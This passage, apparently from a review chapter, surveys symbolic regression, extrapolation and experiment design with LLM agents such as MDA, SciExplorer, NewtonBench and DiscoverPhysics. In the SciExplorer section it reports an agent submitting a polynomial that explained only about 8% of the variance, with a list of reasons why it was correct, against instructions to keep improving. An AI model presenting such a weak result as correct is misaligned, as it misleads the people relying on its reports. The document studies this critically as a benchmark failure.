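Held-out data usually come from a random split of the same table, so they cover the same range as the fitting data. A low error on them shows that a formula interpolates well, but a term that has little effect within that range can dominate outside it.

The rival to the running example, with (r + 2)/r² in place of 1/r^1.5, shows how this happens. At large distances the added 2 becomes negligible and the rival falls as 1/r, so its ratio to the true force grows as the square root of r. By comparison, a formula with the right form but a slightly wrong exponent of 1.48 would be less than 10% off at r = 100.

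Kahlmeyer and colleagues give an example using Newton's law of cooling, in which an object's temperature approaches room temperature exponentially. They fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of data. It matched those data closely but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. PySR's formula extrapolated much better.

*SymbolicArena* measured this loss across many problems, using an accuracy score that drops about seven points for each tenfold increase in error. On noise-free data, PySR's score fell from 70 within the fitting range to 66 outside it, so its error was about four times larger. LLM-SR's score fell from 43 to 33, making its error about 25 times larger, and the pre-trained network E2E's score fell from 57 to 42, making its error about 100 times larger.

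However, the programs ranked almost the same inside and outside the range (correlation 0.98). In-range accuracy can therefore help someone choose a program, though it doesn't show whether a particular formula will hold outside the table's range.

Testing outside the range helps only where the candidate formulas disagree. Kahlmeyer and colleagues use the example of x² and x² + log x, which even slight noise makes indistinguishable when x is large. At x = 100 they differ by 0.05%, and at x = 1,000 the relative difference is even smaller. At x = 0.1, the first formula gives 0.01 and the second gives −2.29.

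## Choosing the next experiment

Anyone who can run the simulator can choose the next input by looking for one where the remaining formulas disagree. The value of the resulting reading depends as much on the noise as on the formulas.

### Where two formulas separate

With k·m1·m2 set to 1, the true law in the running example is 1/r^1.5. A rival law, 2/(r² + r), predicts 2√r/(r + 1) times the true force. The table shows how many readings at a single distance are needed to separate the two laws by three standard errors, if the true law produces the readings. One column uses the simulator's usual 5% noise, and the other uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every distance.

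| Distance r | True force | Rival | Gap | Readings needed, 5% noise | Readings needed, noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 5.7% | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 1.5 | 0.544 | 0.533 | 2.0% | 56 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.333 | 5.7% | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 20% | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.0316 | 0.0182 | 42.5% | 1 | 20 |

If the noise is 5% of the force, one reading at r = 10 is enough to distinguish the formulas, because the gap between their predictions is more than eight times the noise. But a reading there is nearly useless if the noise has a constant size, because the force is so weak that the gap, 0.013, is smaller than the noise. The best distances are then well below 1, where the forces are large and the predictions diverge again. So the user has to know how the noise behaves before picking a query, and can easily find out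 by repeating the same query a few times at two or three distances.

The table treats k as known, which makes the formulas look easier to tell apart than they are. If k is unknown, a program can rescale the rival formula to fit any single reading, so telling them apart takes readings at two or more distances. With 5% noise, one reading at r = 1 and one at r = 10 are still enough.

Suppose the program can also adjust the rival's shape, so that it becomes c/(r² + b·r). It can then choose b and c to make the rival match the true law exactly at any two distances, so telling them apart requires a reading at a third. Four readings are enough if one is at r = 1, two are near r = 3.2 and one is at r = 10. If the distances have to stay between 1 and 4, the equivalent plan takes about 26 readings.

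### Changing one input at a time

In the running example, a user could fix both masses, as BACON would, and vary r. The readings would follow C/r^1.5 for some constant C. Repeating this with other masses would change C but not the exponent, so the exponent must be part of the law, while C depends on the masses.

The program from *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming* frees one variable at a time and decides which parts of a formula to keep by fitting it to several batches of data. The variables not yet freed are held constant within each batch but at different values across batches. If a formula fits every batch well, the program freezes its structure and any constants whose fitted values are the same across batches. Later steps can insert the next variable in place of a constant that varies.

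Freeing one variable at a time makes the search far smaller for some formulas. One example is a product of m sums, (x1 + x2)(x3 + x4)…, with two new variables in each. A program that tries short formulas before long ones must search a space that grows exponentially with m. Freeing one variable at a time needs only a series of small searches, whose number grows linearly with m. The proof assumes noise-free data, and the example suits the method unusually well.

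In tests on random two-variable formulas without noise, the program recovered 64%, 46% and 44% of the formulas with three sets of operators, while ordinary genetic programming recovered 44%, 22% and 32%. These tests did not measure whether the program needs less data. The program also had a lower median error than ordinary genetic programming on 14 of 20 sets of noisy problems. Noise probably interferes with the freezing rule. The program freezes a structure when its mean squared error is below 0.01, and the noise in these tests had a variance of exactly 0.01, so even a correct formula would pass or fail largely by chance.

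Changing one input at a time also wastes readings if the user already knows the general form. For example, the user may know that the law is a product of powers and want its three exponents from four readings. If the user takes a baseline reading and then raises m1, m2 and r in turn, each exponent depends on just two readings. A balanced plan, in which the user raises either none of the inputs or two at once, uses all four readings for every exponent and so halves the variance of each estimate. Changing one input at a time is better when the form is unknown, because each batch of readings then gives a curve in one variable that a program can identify separately.

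Kramer and colleagues raise a more basic problem: the inputs a user can control are often not the variables in the equation. A simulator might accept a launch speed and angle, while its equation of motion contains position and velocity. The program then has to learn how the inputs relate to the variables before it can hold any variable constant.

FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, used controlled variation with real instruments. Zytkow, Zhu and Hussam connected it to an electrochemical cell that detects metal ions (*Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory*, 1990). The program applied voltage pulses to a sample containing copper, lead and cadmium and recorded the current. Each metal produced a peak whose position identified the metal and whose height depended on the metal's concentration.

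FAHRENHEIT first repeated one experiment 20 times to measure the error, collecting 7,200 readings in two hours. The electrode was a drop of mercury that could deteriorate with use, and Zytkow and colleagues used the results to set a limit of seven runs per drop. The program then tried seven pulse heights, located 21 peaks and found six regularities in how the peaks' positions and heights changed. This took 50 minutes, and Zytkow and colleagues estimated that research assistants would have needed several days. FAHRENHEIT saved labour, although people still had to change the electrode and prepare the samples. The experiment doesn't show that the program needed fewer readings than a fixed plan would have.

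FAHRENHEIT also looked for the scope of each equation, the range of inputs over which it holds (Zytkow, 1996). Many later programs can't do this. If a simulator sets its force to zero beyond r = 10, such a search could find the cutoff even when no candidate formula contains one.

### Asking a committee of formulas

Genetic programming produces many formulas that fit the same data. Query by committee uses these formulas to choose the next input. Each formula predicts the output at many possible inputs, and the program runs the next experiment at the input where the predictions differ most. Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson applied this idea to differential equations in 2007, two years before Lipson's work on Eureqa. Their program chose starting conditions for which its candidate models predicted very different behaviour.

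In *Active Learning in Genetic Programming*, Haut, Banzhaf and Punch (2023) measured how much data a committee of formulas saves. Their program starts with three random data points and evolves a population of formulas. To form the committee, it divides the data into up to ten clusters and picks the best formula for each, so the members are accurate in different regions. It then adds the point where the members disagree most, evolves the formulas further, and repeats this until one formula fits perfectly.

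They tested this on 35 of the Feynman equations, with 100 runs per equation and no noise. They left out 37 equations that their program could solve from three points, and 28 that usually needed up to 1,000 points even for moderate results. The best version measured disagreement by differential entropy, which reflects how widely the predictions are spread. It needed no more points than uniform random sampling on 33 of the 35 equations.

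The savings were usually small. Across the 35 equations, the median reduction in the number of points was 10%. Among the 13 that took at least 30 random points, it was 31%. These are some of the larger differences:

| Equation number | Uniform random points | Normally distributed random points | Points chosen by committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88.5 | 82 | 35 |
| 9 | 120.5 | 155.5 | 160 |
| 24 | 49 | 58 | 28 |
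| 27 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 43 | 453 | 82 | 192.5 |

On equation 43, choosing points by committee cut the number of points by more than half, but random points drawn mostly from the middle of the range did even better. Comparing against only one kind of random sampling can therefore exaggerate the benefit of choosing points carefully.

The measure of disagreement also matters. Dividing the spread of the predictions by their average size gave inconsistent results, probably because the ratio becomes huge where the average is close to zero. Haut and colleagues also tried ignoring the formulas and choosing points far from those already in the table. This beat uniform sampling on average but needed more points than uniform sampling on eight equations, compared with four for the standard committee method.

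In *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023) used PySR and took the committee from its Pareto front. On a Gaussian curve from the Feynman set, the committee's points led to the right formula more often than the same number of random points. Their method also needed fewer points than AI Feynman on eight of 12 equations. This is weak evidence about the choice of points, because the two programs search in completely different ways and the published data requirements for AI Feynman were given only as orders of magnitude.

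Their noise tests are harder to interpret. For the formula that gives the distance between two points in polar coordinates, PySR used an average of 213 points without noise and 71 with a noise level of 0.01. Medina and colleagues explain that the average fell because noisy runs often stopped early without finding the right formula. At a noise level of 0.1, PySR never found it.

If every member of a committee drawn from a Pareto front has an equal vote, the program could use queries to rule out formulas that the existing data already make very improbable. The front for the running example includes a bare constant and a formula without m2, and both disagree strongly with the other formulas at extreme inputs.

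### Expected information gain

Bayesian experimental design avoids this by weighting each possibility by its probability. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, give the standard formula for the expected information gain of an experiment d:

EIG(d) = E over y of { H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | y, d)] }

Here θ is whatever the user wants to learn, such as which formula is correct, and y is the experiment's output, which is not yet known. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit when two formulas are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The expression gives the average drop in entropy over all the outputs the experiment might produce, and the best experiment has the largest average drop.

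Suppose the two formulas in the table above are equally probable and the noise is 5%. The expected gain is zero for a reading at r = 1, about 0.2 bits at r = 2, and almost 1 bit at r = 10, where 1 bit is the most that any reading can provide. A committee that used only the raw difference between predictions would instead choose a reading near r = 3.2, where that difference is largest for distances from 1 to 10 but is only about three times the noise.

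The average usually has no exact solution, so Gandhi and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log { p(yₙ | θₙ, d) / [(1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ, d)] }

The program draws a possible truth θₙ, simulates an output yₙ from it, and calculates how probable that output was. It then divides this probability by the average probability of the same output under M other possible truths θₙₘ. The ratio is large when the output clearly distinguishes θₙ from the other possible truths. The calculation can be slow because it requires N × M comparisons for every experiment the program considers.

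Expected information gain also depends on which candidate laws the program includes. Once the program assigns all its probability to 1/r^1.5, every query has zero expected gain, even one at r = 12 that would reveal a cutoff. The method can choose well among the formulas it is given, but new formulas have to come from another source.

### Model Discovery Agent: a language model proposes, Bayes decides

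Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives that job to a language model. The program, MDA, keeps a pool of candidate models and repeats four steps:

1. It fits the constants of every model numerically and calculates each model's probability from its fit and its number of constants.
2. It chooses the experiment on which the models disagree most, weighted by their probabilities. This is a faster approximation to expected information gain.
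3. It runs the experiment and adds the result to the data.
4. If even the best model fits badly, it shows the language model the data and asks for new models. Where available, it also includes the current pool and its errors.

The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests, has no other role. It doesn't choose experiments, fit constants or decide which model to keep.

The chemistry test is closest to symbolic regression. It has 57 simulated reactions, each with a hidden formula that gives the reaction rate from seven inputs, including concentrations, temperature and acidity. MDA started with three readings and chose 22 more. Murphy compared MDA with an existing agent that combines a language model with PySR, and with a language model that predicted new outputs directly from the data in its prompt. MDA reached a given accuracy with substantially fewer experiments than either.

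Three of the reactions show what the formulas looked like after 15 experiments, where an error below 0.05 counts as a pass:

| True law | MDA | Agent with PySR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple saturation (Michaelis–Menten) | Right form, passed | Right form with fitted constants, passed |
| Saturation with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | True law plus unnecessary factors, error 0.033 | Product of powers, including temperature to the power 25.8, error 0.750 |
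| Power of the concentration | Saturating curve, error 0.115 | Close to a power law with small extra factors, error 0.018 |

In the last case, MDA's preferred formula levels off at high concentrations, but the true law doesn't. MDA also probably started with some of the answers in its pool, since the pool contained nine standard reaction mechanisms and nine of the 57 reactions were standard mechanisms.

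In one of the harder reactions, the pool of formulas failed twice, and MDA requested new ones after 6 and 15 experiments. The error dropped sharply when it adopted a formula from the second request. Better experiments could not have achieved this alone, because the pool had no adequate formula until then.

The other two tests used differential equations with hidden variables. The first simulated the blood sugar of 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, and MDA chose four experiments from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. The second simulated neurons with random behaviour, and MDA chose eight electrical stimuli from 90. In both tests, MDA predicted the results of new experiments better than the alternatives did.

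It is less clear how much of this success came from choosing good experiments. In the diabetes test, Murphy fitted SINDy's version for controlled systems to the data that MDA had collected, so MDA's lead over it must have come from better models. In the neuron test, the main comparison was between versions of MDA that all used the same experiments. The versions that modelled the randomness did much better, and that difference also came from modelling. The language model that predicted outputs directly was tested with MDA's experiments and with its own, and MDA beat it in both cases. Only the chemistry test directly checked the choice of experiments, and there Murphy reports some evidence that MDA's choices outperformed random ones.

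All three tests also score predictions instead of exact recovery. Murphy chose this because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same results in every experiment the user can run.

### How well language models choose inputs

MDA uses a numerical rule to choose experiments. A language model can instead choose them by reasoning about the problem, as most of the agents in the next section do. *BoxingGym* measures how good such choices are. It contains ten simulated environments, such as predator and prey populations, animal growth and the spread of a disease. A language model runs up to ten experiments in each. Gandhi and colleagues calculate the expected information gain of each experiment the model chooses and subtract it from the highest expected gain among 100 random experiments. They call the difference regret, and lower regret is better.

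GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested, all of which are now old. One model with 32 billion parameters chose less informative experiments but still predicted well in some environments.

After ten experiments, language models often predicted better when the prompt hid what the numbers meant. In some cases, a model that was told the meaning made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin, and kept it when the data contradicted it. In an environment about choosing between immediate and delayed rewards, more experiments increased the error. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models did not reliably help, because it tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

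The regret score has two limits as a guide to equation discovery. It compares each choice with the best of 100 random experiments, so a model can have high regret and still choose better than a typical random draw. It also measures information about the constants of the correct model, with the form of that model already given. In the running example, it would reward queries that pin down k, which may not be the ones that distinguish r^1.5 from r².

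*MOBLLM* (Binbas, 2025), a master's-level study at MIT, compared inputs chosen by language models with random ones more directly. The models chose inputs for hidden functions of one variable and for a simulated physical system, and also proposed the formulas. They did better than baselines that used random inputs. Models with around 70 billion parameters did not always beat models with around 8 billion, and adding constraints in plain language did not consistently make the formulas more accurate.

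Random inputs are a weak baseline for a function of one variable, because evenly spaced points avoid the gaps and clusters that random sampling leaves. The committee results suggest the same caution, since changing the distribution of random points sometimes saved more data than choosing points by the committee's disagreement. A stronger test of a language model's choices would run the same formula-fitting program on three sets of readings: one chosen by the model, one spread evenly, and one chosen by expected information gain.

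## Agents that run their own experiments

Unlike MDA, most language-model agents leave the whole job to the model, which chooses the inputs, analyses the outputs, writes the equation and decides when to stop.

### One investigation by SciExplorer

Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, introduced SciExplorer, which gives a language model general tools for running the hidden simulator, executing Python code, drawing plots that the model can look at, and comparing two lists of numbers. They added the comparison tool because the model was overconfident about how well its equations matched the data. For every kind of system, the model gets the same instructions to list many hypotheses, run at least five varied experiments, and give no final answer until it is sure it cannot improve its hypothesis.

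In one run, the hidden system was a particle moving along a line with two valleys, with weak friction and a slight constant push:

d²q/dt² = 1.625q − 4.528q³ − 0.043·(dq/dt) + 0.1

The agent, which used GPT-5 Pro, knew only that the system had one coordinate and obeyed an ordinary differential equation. It went through these steps:

1. It released the particle from rest at five positions between −1 and 1, then launched it from the centre at five different velocities.
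2. It plotted velocity against position. The curves spiralled slowly into two separate points, which suggested two valleys and weak friction. A small difference between left and right suggested a constant push.
3. It estimated accelerations from the recorded velocities and fitted αq − βq³ to them. The fit had an R² of 0.983.
4. It added friction and a constant, which raised R² to 0.99997. A q⁵ term and more complicated kinds of friction made almost no difference, so it left them out.
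5. It checked the friction separately by measuring how acceleration changed with velocity at each position. The slope was nearly the same everywhere.
6. It simulated its equation from all ten starting states and from new random ones, and the results matched the hidden system almost perfectly.

All four coefficients were within 0.04% of the true values. The agent also checked that the particle lost energy at the rate its friction term implied. In another run, where a particle orbited an attracting point away from the origin, the agent checked energy and angular momentum. Both should stay constant, so a drift would have revealed a missing force or a misplaced centre.

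The simulator added no noise, which made the agent's job easier. The agent differentiated velocities recorded about every 0.001 time units. Noise of only 0.01 in those velocities would have given each acceleration an error of about 7, more than twice the largest acceleration at the starting positions. Step 4 would then have been much harder, since no equation could have reached an R² close to 1. Every term in the equation is also in SINDy's usual polynomial library, so ordinary sparse regression should find the equation from the same trajectories. The agent's contribution was to choose the starting states and the terms without a user.

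### Familiar and unfamiliar systems

Nägele and Marquardt gave SciExplorer five attempts at each of 19 mechanical systems, including pendulums, coupled oscillators and particles attracting each other by gravity. The agent found the correct model at least once for 17 of the systems. It also had six attempts at each of 12 equations for waves and fields on a line of 100 points, and it recovered 11 of them at least once.

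Its experiments on waves were often well designed. It would send in weak waves of several wavelengths to find how frequency depended on wavelength, then make the waves stronger to see whether the frequency changed. In one run, a model in which each point affected only its nearest neighbours fitted the frequencies with an error of 0.246. Adding the next-nearest neighbours reduced the error to 0.0057, and the true equation contains that longer-range term.

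The third group of tests used interacting quantum spins. SciExplorer identified many standard models, but it had more trouble when it could observe only some of the spins. In all six attempts at one system with two adjustable settings, it found the right structure but missed a factor of two.

Repeated attempts improve these results a lot. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, so a 40% chance per attempt becomes 92%. The user still has to identify the successful attempt, but this is fairly easy with a simulator, because they can test each proposed equation with new experiments. When asked to pick its best attempt, SciExplorer also reliably chose a correct one if there was one. If none was correct, it often chose a model with the right general behaviour over the most accurate one.

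The agent did worst on systems unlike any well-known model. In one, a particle moved in two dimensions under a force directed along the line to the origin. At distance r, the force was

−(0.6r + 0.8·cos 6r)

The agent worked out that the force was central, depended only on position and involved no friction. Its plots also showed the force rising and falling regularly with distance. But it tried only smooth alternatives and settled on a polynomial that explained only about 8% of the variance in the data. It submitted this as its final answer, with a list of reasons why it was correct, although its instructions were to keep going while improvement was possible. Nägele and Marquardt point out that a launch at high radial speed would have shown several peaks and troughs in the force.

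This failure suggests that the agent depends on recognising a familiar kind of system. A cosine of distance is a short expression, so the search for a formula was not especially hard. PySR could have tried one if its operators had included cosine.

### What the test without tools leaves open

Nägele and Marquardt tested which parts of SciExplorer mattered by removing them one at a time on two systems, a double pendulum and the particle attracted to an off-centre point. Without code, the agent sometimes found the right form but never accurate constants. Limiting it to a single experiment or taking away its plots particularly hurt its performance on the second system.

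A language model with no tools failed to find an accurate model of either system. It was given plots of as many trajectories as the full agent had used, but with random starting states. This doesn't show that choosing experiments helped, because the test changed both the tools and the experiments. The loss of code alone could explain the failure, since an agent that chose its own experiments but had no code also failed to find accurate constants. A fair test would keep every tool and randomise only the starting states.

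SciExplorer's success depended heavily on the language model it used. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of GPT-5 Pro, it never found the true model of either system. Across all attempts with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, it found a true model only once.

### NewtonBench: altered laws inside larger systems

SciExplorer's tests used mostly textbook systems, where remembered physics is a great help. NewtonBench uses altered laws. Zheng and colleagues started with 12 physical laws and made nine versions of each, three at each level of difficulty. They changed an operator or an exponent once or twice to make an easy version, then made one or two further changes for each harder level. The running example is one of the easy laws:

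| Level | Law |
|---|---|
| Original | F = G·m1·m2 / r² |
| Easy | F = G′·m1·m2 / r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′·(m1·m2)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′·(m1 + m2)² / r^1.5 |

The units of the constant change with each version so that the equation stays consistent. As a result, units cannot reveal the new exponents.

Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the first, the agent sets the law's inputs and reads its output directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a simple or complex system, and the agent sees only what the whole system returns. For example, one simple system contains an altered law for the speed of sound, v. The agent chooses the gas, its temperature and the distance d to a wall, and receives the time t that an echo takes to return. The prompt explains how echoes work, so the agent can calculate v = 2d/t and then look for the law that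 determines v. Complex systems require more steps of this kind.

An agent gets up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 sets of inputs in each. The main tests had no noise. A language model judged whether the final equation had the right form, and it agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs.

Models can't solve NewtonBench's tasks from memory alone. GPT-4.1 and two other models scored zero when they saw only a description of each task, even after a hint that the law was altered. But GPT-4.1 solved 35% of LLM-SRBench's rearranged Feynman equations without data. Older models solved far fewer, so that set has become much easier to answer from memory. Textbook knowledge still helps on NewtonBench, because an easy altered law differs from the original by only one or two changes.

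Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, four times each. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 75.9%. These are its scores without a code tool:

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

A harder law made little difference to GPT-5 when the model could query the law directly. GPT-5 had more trouble when it had to work backwards through the system, and combining this with a harder law reduced performance much more than either did separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 96.5% on the easiest tasks to 16.7% on the hardest, and no other model reached 6% on the hardest.

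The effect of the surrounding system also depended on the physics. Averaged over the models, accuracy on the laws of heat transfer fell from 68% in the easiest setting to 3.3% in complex systems, while accuracy on the speed of sound fell only from 60% to 45%. The complex heat-transfer system has four other equations between the law and the output, and the acoustic one has two.

The limit on experiments was rarely the problem. An agent could query up to 200 sets of inputs, but GPT-5 used 29 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 15. GPT-4.1 used 81, more than any other model, and solved only 5.8% of the tasks.

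One of GPT-4.1's failures was on the running example. When it held the masses fixed and doubled the distance from 4 to 8, the force fell by a factor of 2.83, which is 2^1.5. An inverse-square law would have given a factor of 4. GPT-4.1 had the data it needed to find the exponent of 1.5, but it submitted a law with r² instead.

### Why code helped weak models and hurt strong ones

Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests with a tool that let the agents run Python. All five models that had scored below 40% improved, and all six above 40% got worse:

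| Model | Solved, no code | Solved, with code | Experiments, no code | Experiments, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | 29 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | 21 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | 23 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | 18 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | 20 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | 8 | 7 |
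| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | 18 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | 81 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | 37 | 18 |

The gains came from using code for arithmetic that GPT-4.1 could not do alone. In the running example, it used code to compare the forces with an inverse-square law, found that the ratio was not constant, and tested 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4. The best exponent was 1.5.

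Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models do worse with code because they can already do the arithmetic, so they use code to fit formulas, settle on one that is good enough and stop exploring alternatives. In one example, the heat in a simulator depended on the 2.5th power of a variable c. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the exponent from the ratios between readings. With code, it tested whole-number powers, rejected them all, and then submitted the textbook law, which it had rejected first.

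To test this idea more broadly, Zheng and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning. They counted "alternatively" and "what if" among the signs of exploration, and "fit", "calculate" and "test" among the signs of the opposite. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could make one code call instead of none, the share of exploration words fell sharply. In Qwen3-235B, which did better with code, the share stayed about the same. But a model with a code tool has more reason to write "fit" and "calculate", whether or not it has stopped considering other laws. Zheng and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive, not causal.

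The number of experiments supports the explanation only weakly. Every model ran fewer experiments when it had access to code, including the five that improved. GPT-4.1 cut its experiments by more than half and tripled its score. Among the six strong models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 cut experiments the most and lost the most points, which fits the explanation. But GPT-5-mini lost five points while running almost as many experiments as it did without code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 30% fewer and lost less than two points.

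Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost the most, also went from writing about 32,000 tokens per task on average to 18,000, while the other strong models' totals barely changed. Less reasoning overall might explain its loss just as well as less exploration does. The losses of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are each only about two standard errors, so some of them may be partly due to chance, although all six models are unlikely to have declined by chance. A better test would require the strong models to run as many experiments with code as they do without it.

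### How little noise it took

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of noise only on GPT-5-mini. Gaussian noise at a level of 0.0001 reduced its accuracy by 12% to 16%. More noise reduced it further, and access to code did not help.

Whether this is extreme fragility depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is proportional to the output, readings of the running example at r = 1 and r = 10 would still determine the exponent to within about 0.0001, so an agent that failed would be handling its data badly. If the noise has a fixed size, it is larger than the force between two unit masses at unit distance, which is 0.000067 in this benchmark. An agent could then get a clear reading only by using larger masses or shorter distances.

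The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. Under the judge's instructions, an exponent of 2.02 counts as different from 2, so an agent that reports a fitted 1.4997 without rounding it to 1.5 can fail. Predictive error stayed fairly stable while exact recovery fell, as you would expect if many of the wrong answers were near misses. Rounding the exponents in the submitted equations and scoring them again would be a simple check.

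### DiscoverPhysics: worlds with hidden causes

Unlike NewtonBench, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) doesn't tell the agent which variables matter. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, 11 of which are kept private so that developers can't train models on them. In one world, the attraction fades exponentially with distance. In another, the force switches between attraction and repulsion over time. Others contain a steady drift in one direction, an extra dimension that changes the force at short range, or particles that the agent cannot see.

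The agent places test particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives their positions and velocities. The main tests add 5% noise to the positions. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits a short explanation of the physics and a Python program that predicts the motion. The program may contain up to five adjustable constants, which the benchmark fits to the agent's own data. The agent passes only if its predictions have a mean squared error below 10% of the variance in the test trajectories and a language-model judge, using an expert's marking guide, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

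Eleven models each made five attempts at every world. The six strongest were:

| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
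| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half the worlds, and only with five attempts, although Wiemann and colleagues summarise the results as the strongest agents passing about half. The models they tested date from early 2026, and the NewtonBench models from 2025, so neither set of scores is a good guide to what current agents can do. Such scores can become outdated quickly, as the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows.

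Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of individual attempts and 50% of the worlds within five attempts. If every world were equally hard, five independent attempts at each would have passed 78% of them. Its failures were concentrated in certain worlds, where trying again did not help. Most of these worlds had hidden structure, such as unseen particles, several species of particle that looked alike, or an extra dimension.

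In one of these, 10 invisible particles and 20 visible ones attracted the agent's test particles. GPT-5.5 explained the motion with a general pull towards the centre plus a force from the visible particles, using five adjustable constants. Its predictions failed and its explanation scored 0.2. It could have looked for the missing particles by releasing test particles from rest in empty regions and seeing where they went.

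An agent sometimes misses a hidden cause because of the measurements it happens to take. Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force differed only in their random seed. In the first, the agent noticed that velocities were oscillating, measured over longer times and found the law. In the second, it saw what looked like a 1/r attraction and tested this guess over shorter and shorter times. The strength of the force follows cos(πt/2), which changes by less than 5% in the first 0.2 time units, so these tests could only support this guess. The agent submitted the wrong law in round five, with 11 rounds unused.

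### Chosen experiments against random ones

*DiscoverPhysics* tests whether agents do better when they choose their own experiments, a comparison that SciExplorer lacked. In a second version of the test, the program draws the particles' starting states at random instead of letting the agent choose them, but the agent keeps its tools and still proposes and fits laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose the starting states themselves. Models with downloadable weights showed little difference, so their choices were apparently no more useful than random ones.

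The two leading models also used extra rounds differently. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 with two, four or eight rounds, but its pass rate and explanation score hardly rose after four. Claude kept improving and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanation score at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

This is better evidence than SciExplorer's that strong agents can choose useful experiments. But random starting states are a weak baseline, and a sensible fixed plan might do as well as the agents. In the alternating world, a plan that always included long measurement times would have avoided the failure above.

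Some agents also coped with noise much better than GPT-5-mini did in NewtonBench. In a world with 26 particles and a steady drift, Claude Opus 4.7 kept a high explanation score with 50% noise. When two identical experiments gave different results, it raised noise and chaos as possible causes and planned repeated runs to average. In a world with only two particles, where each experiment returns far fewer readings to average, explanation scores fell sharply above 20% noise. The two benchmarks' noise results are not directly comparable, because explanation scores measure whether the explanation is right, which is less demanding than finding an exact exponent.

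### When prediction and explanation come apart

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error in *DiscoverPhysics*, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. On the 11 public worlds, GPT-5.5's predictions were accurate enough in 35 of 55 runs, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 must therefore have passed fewer worlds mostly because of its explanations.

One cause also occurs with fixed tables of data. A flexible equation can closely match the true law over the tested range, and more data then improves its constants without revealing that its form is wrong. That would explain why GPT-5.5's error kept falling after four rounds while its explanation score stayed level. The agent also has little reason to look further, because the fitting tool reports only the size of the error and does not indicate whether there are hidden particles or a force that changes with time.

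The marking may be another cause. In one world, the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the operator behind ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 proposed an attraction of about 0.16/r² per unit of source strength. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an error of 0.0005, but the judge gave its explanation 0.5 because it did not identify the fractional operator.

That mark may be unfair. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian with a power of one-half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159. If the world uses that power, Qwen3.5 found the right force law and lost marks for not naming the equation behind it, even though no experiment with these particles could have distinguished the two descriptions.

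The judge was more lenient in a world modelled on the expansion of the universe. Claude Opus 4.7 received full marks there for describing an outward push that grew with distance, although it never mentioned expansion. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, is a weakness. They argue that the judge did not simply favour Claude models, because it rated GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.7 at the three smaller round limits, but it could still have other biases. For someone who wants the simulator's equation, the force law matters more than its name, so a score for exact recovery of that law would have been a useful third measure.

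### Evidence that agents ignore

In several of these failures, the agent already had evidence against its answer. SciExplorer's plots showed a repeating force, GPT-4.1 had readings that ruled out r², and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted a law that its own code had rejected.

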